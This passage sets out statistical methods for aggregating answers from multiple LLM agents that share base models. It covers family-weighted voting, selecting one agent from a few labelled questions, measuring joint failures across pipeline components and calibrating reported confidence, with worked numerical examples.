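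*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows why it is difficult to correct for dependence without knowing the correct answers. Of the study's 13 agents, six were built on Llama 3.2, four on Qwen 2.5, and one on each of three other base models. One of the study's methods gives the agents that share a base model a combined weight of one. Suppose the six Llama agents and one of the last three choose answer A, while the four Qwen agents and the other two choose B. A majority vote chooses A by 7 to 6, but the weighted vote chooses B by 3 to 2.

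On 160 questions from MMLU, the weighted vote was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a majority vote. It did better because the largest family, Llama, was also the least accurate. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates reliability from agreement, ranked the Llama agents highest and scored only 50%. CARE scored 58%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the majority vote.

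Reducing the largest family's weight usually hurts when that family is the most accurate. Berti-Equille formed hundreds of smaller pools from the 13 agents and compared a slightly more elaborate version of the family weighting with a majority vote. On MMLU, the weighting helped in 98% of the random pools whose largest family was not the most accurate, but hurt in 84% of those whose largest family was. Neither of two statistics that can be calculated without the correct answers reliably distinguished the two cases.

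Using a few correct answers to choose one agent worked better than any of these methods. Berti-Equille used 20 labelled MMLU questions to choose the best agent, which was then right on about 80% of the other questions. Choosing an agent this way also beat every voting method on two of the other three benchmarks, while on the third nearly all the agents were right anyway. The advantage would be smaller in a pool of equally accurate agents, but labelling 20 questions takes little effort and can show whether one agent stands out.

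### Measuring joint failure

A somewhat larger labelled set lets a designer measure shared failure directly. The procedure has four steps:

1. *Log every step.* Run the whole pipeline on items with known answers, and record whether each component and the final answer are right. Also record the input that each component received, the model and prompt versions, and any lost calls.
2. *Count joint failures.* Note how many components failed on each item and whether their wrong answers matched.
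3. *Compare the counts with the product.* Do this separately for each kind of case, since an average can hide the hard ones.
4. *Calibrate the final answer.* Group the items by the confidence that the pipeline reports, and replace that figure with the share of final answers in the group that were right. Then check the new figures on items set aside for this purpose.

Suppose a designer tests three components on 500 items, and each is wrong on 50 of them.

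| Components wrong | Items expected if independent | Items observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364.5 | 388 |
| One | 121.5 | 85 |
| Two | 13.5 | 16 |
| Three | 0.5 | 11 |

If the components are serial steps, the relevant figure is in the first row. All three are right on 77.6% of items, compared with the 72.9% expected if their errors were independent. If the components are redundant, the main concern is that all three fail together 22 times as often as expected (last row). In a vote between two options, the majority would be wrong on the 27 items in the last two rows, about twice the expected number.

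The designer can also use the counts to test the beta-factor model. With a shared fraction of about 21%, the model accounts for the 11 items on which all three components fail, but it predicts only nine on which exactly two fail, and 16 were observed. The excess may mean that some causes make two components fail but not the third. The designer could then look for something those two share, such as a prompt or a retrieved document.

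Joint failures are rare, so even 500 items give only a rough estimate of their rate. With 11 joint failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rate at which all three components fail runs from about 1% to 4%. If a test finds no joint failures, the upper 95% limit is about three divided by the number of items. A designer would therefore need about 3,000 different items with no joint failures to show that three components fail together on less than 0.1% of items.

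A designer can calibrate the final answer without a correct model of the dependence. Suppose the tax-credit pipeline reports 96% confidence on 200 labelled cases, and 168 of its answers are right. It should report about 84% for such cases, whether the excess confidence came from the checker, from shared difficulty or from something else. The designer would need to repeat the measurement after any change to a model, a prompt or the mix of cases. In the earlier mixture, all five steps succeeded on 95% of easy cases and 4.6% of hard ones, so the overall success rate is 77% when a fifth of the cases are hard and 50% when half are.

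Better calibration does not remove shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič used labelled questions to correct their models' overall tendency to estimate too high or too low. With this correction, combining thirty answers reduced error by a median of 4.3% relative to a single uncorrected answer, compared with 1.5% without it. The error specific to each question hardly changed, because an adjustment based only on the model's estimate is the same whether the quantity is large or the model has overestimated a small one.
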